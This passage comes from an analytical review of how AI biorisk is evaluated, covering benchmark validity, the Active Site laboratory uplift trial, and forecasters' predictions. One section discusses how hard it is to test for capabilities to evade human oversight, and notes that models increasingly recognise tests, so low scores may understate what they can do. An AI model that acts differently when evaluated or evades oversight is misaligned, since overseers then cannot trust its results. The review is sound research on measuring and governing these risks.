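Outsiders could not judge how strong a rule-out was. Reed and colleagues studied the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. None gave full details of elicitation or stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusions. In the invented example, this would mean not knowing whether a low score left a 2% or a 13% chance.

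Evaluations other than benchmarks were often even harder to interpret. In one of Anthropic's trials, the baseline for participants with only internet access was 25%, and one threshold for concern was a fivefold improvement on that baseline by participants who had the model's help. Anthropic didn't publish the range of the scale, so Ho and Berg wonder whether meeting the threshold would require a score of 125%.

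### Weak evidence and justified precautions

Ho and Berg conclude that the evaluations were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in tightening its protections. Both conclusions can hold because low scores would have been evidence of safety. By 2025, models were exceeding the scores of human experts on most of these benchmarks, so Anthropic no longer had that evidence, even though the high scores added little evidence of danger.

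Whether that is enough to act on depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that leaving a dangerous model unprotected is ten times as bad as protecting a harmless one. Precautions are then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. An evaluator who starts at 20% should take precautions before seeing any score, and a high score would not change that decision. A low score can justify relaxing them only if elicitation was good, because the chance of danger then falls to 2%. With poor elicitation it falls only to 13%, which is still above the threshold.

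The weak point is the starting probability. A sceptic who starts at 1% ends up at just under 2% after the same high score, and should leave the model unprotected. People whose starting estimates are so far apart can't settle their disagreement with component tests like this one.

Ho and Berg consider two reasons for starting with a low estimate. One is that virology needs manual skill, which people learn through practice and no written test can measure. The other is that it needs well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. They accept that the evaluations largely missed both obstacles, but doubt that manual skill matters more than other bottlenecks and note that many people already have access to laboratories.

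By late 2026 Anthropic was defending its biological safeguards on other grounds. In an October reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed them to "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and to possible attempts at misuse that the company had blocked. Uplift trials measure something closer to the outcome of interest than any set of questions does. But Amodei was answering a critic, and his remark leaves out how large the effects were and whether participants did any laboratory work.

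### Is it worth running imperfect tests?

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) objected to inferring from a model's component skills that it could enable a biological attack. They argued that an attacker needs an idea, information, a physical agent and a way to release it, and that access to information usually helps only at an early stage. They knew of no experiment connecting what people learned from a language model to success at the later stages, and recommended analysing every stage of an attack, including access to materials and laboratories, instead of only models' knowledge of biology.

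This criticism applies to component tests from any period. Peppin and colleagues' conclusion about the danger itself is now mostly of historical interest, because it concerned the models of 2024 and earlier, and it was stronger than their evidence supported. They relied partly on a RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100, in which people planned attacks on paper. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from using a language model, which they took as a sign that the models did not meaningfully increase the risk. This inference is also a rule-out, so it is only as reliable as the studies' chance of detecting a real benefit, and small studies often miss real effects.

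SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends component tests. It ranks evaluations above arguments from first principles and below real-world studies of uplift, with actual attacks or near misses as the most conclusive evidence. Its case for evaluations is largely about cost. Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on each new model costs a fraction of that, while an uplift study large enough to be informative costs millions. Researchers might repeat such a study once a year, by which time developers have released newer models.

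SecureBio, which builds these tests and so has an interest in the answer, concedes that the link between scores and potential harm is "poorly understood" and that a determined user may get more out of a model than a standard test does. It still argues that when a properly elicited model performs badly, evaluators can be more confident that the model poses no corresponding risk. It adds that wrongly ruling out a risk is far worse than raising a false alarm.

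The two sides disagree more about what to do when evidence is missing than about benchmarks. Peppin and colleagues question whether biological risk deserves so much attention until somebody has demonstrated it. SecureBio thinks that waiting for a demonstration is itself dangerous, and the possible harm is a good reason to accept weaker evidence than a drug regulator would. But it also means that the rule-outs SecureBio defends need strong evidence, since even a small remaining chance of harm may justify precautions. SecureBio's argument was also strongest when models did badly. Once they pass a test, rerunning it is cheap but no longer reassuring, and the test's creators have to write a harder one.

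SecureBio's most promising suggestion is to use a few expensive uplift studies to check many cheap benchmarks. If participants in an uplift study failed because a model gave bad advice at some point, researchers could look for a benchmark that detects the same weakness, then use it to see whether newer models still have it. Vaccine researchers similarly use an easily measured immune response to estimate protection from disease. A benchmark that passed this check would have some criterion validity, which difficulty alone does not give any of the three biology benchmarks.

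### Capabilities nobody tested

Evaluators can't rule out a capability that none of their tests covers. Citing a study of 194,955 benchmark questions, Caban (2026) claims in *Measurement Without Validity* that the capabilities central to loss of control, such as evading human oversight, have no coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus".

The study behind the number is much narrower. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) listed 23 benchmarks from the public documents of five developers. It analysed five of these and added Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. The general-knowledge test MMLU and the bias benchmark BBQ supplied 89% of the questions in the six benchmarks. An AI model sorted every question by the capabilities and tendencies named in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It found 17 questions on chemical,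 biological, radiological or nuclear threats and none on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

The zeros partly reflect how Prandi and colleagues chose the benchmarks. They did not analyse SecureBio's tests, which were on the longer list. They also excluded coding benchmarks as having little direct relevance to safety, although Pistillo and Stix note that Anthropic had used coding tasks to judge how autonomously Claude 3.5 Sonnet could act.

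The sorting is also hard to check. The AI model agreed well with human experts on a sample of 597 questions (a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities), but questions on weapons were so rare that the sample probably contained none. This agreement is therefore little evidence that the model would have classified such questions correctly.

A developer can't use scores on general knowledge and social bias to show that a model is unable to escape human control. More suitable tests may not be able to show this yet either. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

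Developers have to make the judgment anyway. The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) starts with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Models increasingly recognise tests, which makes poor performance weaker evidence that they lack a capability. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

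METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July, though only as a best guess. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but removed nothing.

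On this view, most of the reassurance comes from ruling out dangerous capabilities, and it will weaken as models improve unless safeguards or alignment also improve. In November, METR did a second review, with much more access, of the risk that AI systems would speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Pistillo and Stix wanted early warnings so that people would have time to respond, but nearly four months had passed and reviewers with extensive private data could still say only that the warning might have been due.

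## Trials and forecasts that compare benchmarks with real performance

Researchers can check a biology benchmark against laboratory work, though not against real attacks. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to see whether AI models would help them with tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial was the largest of its kind, and the models used had already outscored most virologists on written questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

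### The Active Site trial

The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to a group with only the internet. The other 77 also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

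Hong and colleagues preregistered their main outcome, which was completing three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a virus that can't replicate on its own. Four people with access to models completed all three, compared with five people without. If models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about three times in four (P = 0.759).

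The rates for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Cell culture came closest to a statistically significant difference (68.8% against 55.3%, P = 0.059). The test was one-sided, checking only for a benefit from models, so it required less evidence of a benefit than a two-sided test would. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). But people may stop attending because their work is going badly, so this comparison loses some of the protection of random assignment.

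There were only nine completions in total, so luck matters a great deal. If two more people with models had finished, their group's rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the 6.6% for the group without models. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting completions by about three-quarters or multiplying them by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks were much harder than expected. If models doubled the odds of finishing, the rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and the researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

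They therefore pooled the five tasks in an unplanned analysis, and estimated that models raise the chance of success on a typical single task 1.4-fold (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32-fold (0.69 to 2.35). At the top of that range, about 15% of novices would finish. The trial is good evidence against a fivefold effect in mid-2025, but not against a doubling.

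People with models also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues split the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps follow one another, so a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead, which makes this result less decisive. In an analysis that accounts for the order, the probability that models gave some benefit was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The models most likely helped a little, and more with getting started than with finishing.

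Smaller trials add little to this. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common procedure with bacteria. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four in the o1 group and three in the internet group had succeeded. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, so these rates are a poor guide to what novices can do alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift, but a trial that small could easily miss it.

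### The same generation of models at a computer

Models helped novices far more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but that number is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, a little more than threefold, which is fairer to compare with the 1.4 from the laboratory. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the benchmark of troubleshooting questions, the novices' average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' 22%.

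This study had a weaker design than Active Site's. Ten people answered all the short questions, switching between the two conditions, so those results depend heavily on how the ten worked. One exception was a long virology design exercise, on which people without models scored slightly higher (58% against 53%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that giving everyone the key scientific paper beforehand removed much of what models could have added.

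Both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference in results. The participants, hours and tasks differed, but the most important difference is probably how each study measured success. Zhang and colleagues used the benchmark itself. A novice who copies the model's answers gets the model's score, and many would have scored higher that way, since models working alone often beat the people using them. On one molecular biology benchmark, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with models scored 25%. The study shows that novices can gain part of a model's benchmark performance by using it, but it can't show that the score predicts anything outside the benchmark. Active Site's participants had to produce physical samples that met a standard, which is much closer to what evaluators worry about.

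For this reason, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written benchmarks with those from laboratories. It recommends separately measuring how well people find information, plan, troubleshoot, do the physical work and recover from failure.

Active Site's trial is still not a full test of criterion validity. A full test would compare models with different scores to see whether the higher-scoring ones help people more. Participants in the trial had all the models at once, so it provides only one data point on how scores relate to benefits. High virology scores evidently don't guarantee a large benefit for novices, but scores and benefits may still rise together.

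### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Cloning is the task where a benchmark and the laboratory work match most closely. Active Site chose its models partly for their scores on a benchmark of cloning problems, but cloning was the only task that a smaller share of people completed with models than without them. Lack of manual skill is an obvious explanation, and some readers took the trial to confirm that tacit knowledge was the main barrier.

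In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) checked this against participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Participants had to choose the right materials and method before touching any lab equipment, and they needed only a computer to do so. The original analysis counted 56 people with access to models as having requested the correct materials. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 ended up using a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so the manual work was less of an obstacle than it first seemed.

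The 41% may be too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. The counts also cover only the group with models, and 18% of the internet group completed the task without one, so the counts don't measure how much good advice would have added.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. The benchmarks do not test the second ability. Hong and colleagues note that experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. If the construct is the ability to guide a beginner, the benchmarks lack content validity because they leave out what a beginner would ask and how a beginner would judge the answers.

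### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without models and 27% would with them. The actual rates were 6.6% without models and 5.2% with them.

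The superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% without models and 16% with them, and the virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. These groups are small and the differences between them are noisy. The superforecasters were nearly right about novices working without models but expected models to double the success rate. The virologists greatly overestimated how often novices would succeed without models, but they expected models to raise the rate by only a third, which is close to the ratio of 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated. The virologists were therefore not obviously worse at predicting how much AI would help, although ratios of group medians are only a rough guide to what individuals believed.

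Respondents changed their views of the danger only slightly when they learned the results. Among the 65 who answered a second survey, the median probability of a major human-caused outbreak (at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage) in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty people kept their estimate and nine raised it. A small change seems right, since the trial did not rule out a moderate effect and the outbreak definition includes laboratory accidents, which may have nothing to do with novices using AI. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical future trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, a result that would raise the median to 0.7%.

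The Forecasting Research Institute had already surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025). Most expected no model to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

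Across the two surveys, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated uplift, but there is little evidence that this is a general rule. The evidence comes mainly from one benchmark and one trial, and the two panels answered different kinds of question, one about a date and the other about a success rate. The second panel also overestimated how well novices would do without models, so part of its error had nothing to do with AI. Hong and colleagues point out that forecasters also tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments.

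In the earlier survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the top team on the virology test. A model then matched that team, but the later panel's median was again 0.3%. The later panel consisted of different people, used a slightly different definition of the outcome, and may have expected better safeguards. Still, a forecast based on the fivefold increase would have been far above the later panel's estimate, which is a reason to be wary of forecasts that tie a level of danger to a benchmark score.

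### How far the result extends

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. After seeing the results, the institute's forecasters expected 7% of novices with models to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts look low given that 2026 models offer better advice on cloning, though novices would have to apply that advice successfully over eight weeks of laboratory work for the completion rate to rise.

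Participants may also have got less help from the models than they could have. Two in five never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Heavier users did no better at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple link between use and success. But people who are struggling may ask more questions, so this comparison can't show whether using the models more helps. A determined attacker might practise for months or use tools that other people build around a model, but would also have to obtain the fully equipped laboratory and all the materials that the trial provided. The trial could therefore understate or overstate the real danger.

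Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. SecureBio expects that the first offenders would more likely be people who were already almost capable and needed a little help. Such people can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, so models probably become useful to them sooner. Novices are still worth studying because they far outnumber trained biologists, but a warning based on novices' success will come late. Because the groups differ in this way, validating a benchmark for one doesn't validate it for the other. The expert-written virology questions, for example, may better indicate how much a model helps a graduate student than how much it helps a philosophy undergraduate.

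### Using trials to check benchmarks

Trials are also slow. Luca Righetti of METR, a senior author on the Active Site study, writes that developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Money was a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Benchmarks are much cheaper to rerun, but models beat most of them within months, which removes much of that saving.

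Righetti proposes running a trial of several models about every six months and using the results to validate the benchmarks that developers run in between. These trials would supply the data for SecureBio's proposal to check cheap benchmarks against trial results and find what it calls "correlates of uplift". The cloning analysis is an early attempt at this kind of comparison, but it can't yet show how many more participants would have succeeded with the right advice.

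Because of the general factor, almost any capability benchmark will seem to track uplift if uplift grows over time, even a benchmark with no biology in it. Such a correlation is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark predicts uplift. With two trials a year, it would take a long time to identify the useful benchmarks. Ho and Berg found that most public multiple-choice benchmarks of biological risk had saturated rapidly, so a benchmark might stop distinguishing between models before anyone had validated it.

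Researchers could learn faster by giving stronger and weaker models to different groups in the same trial. Righetti says that adding a model is straightforward once the participants are there. But if researchers divided 153 people into more groups, even fewer in each would complete the whole task, so they would have to compare the groups on individual steps, where success is more common.

Righetti's schedule depends on developers being able to correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. For downloadable models, the evidence therefore has to come before release, when there is little time to collect it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction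 of a dangerous virus with help from either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. The novices did no laboratory work, the results were not statistically significant, and Reflection's own laboratory trials were still at an early stage in November. The trial also compared Beam with another AI model, whereas Active Site's comparison was with the internet alone. Even a large trial of this kind could show only that Beam was no more helpful than Kimi K3, which might itself be very helpful.
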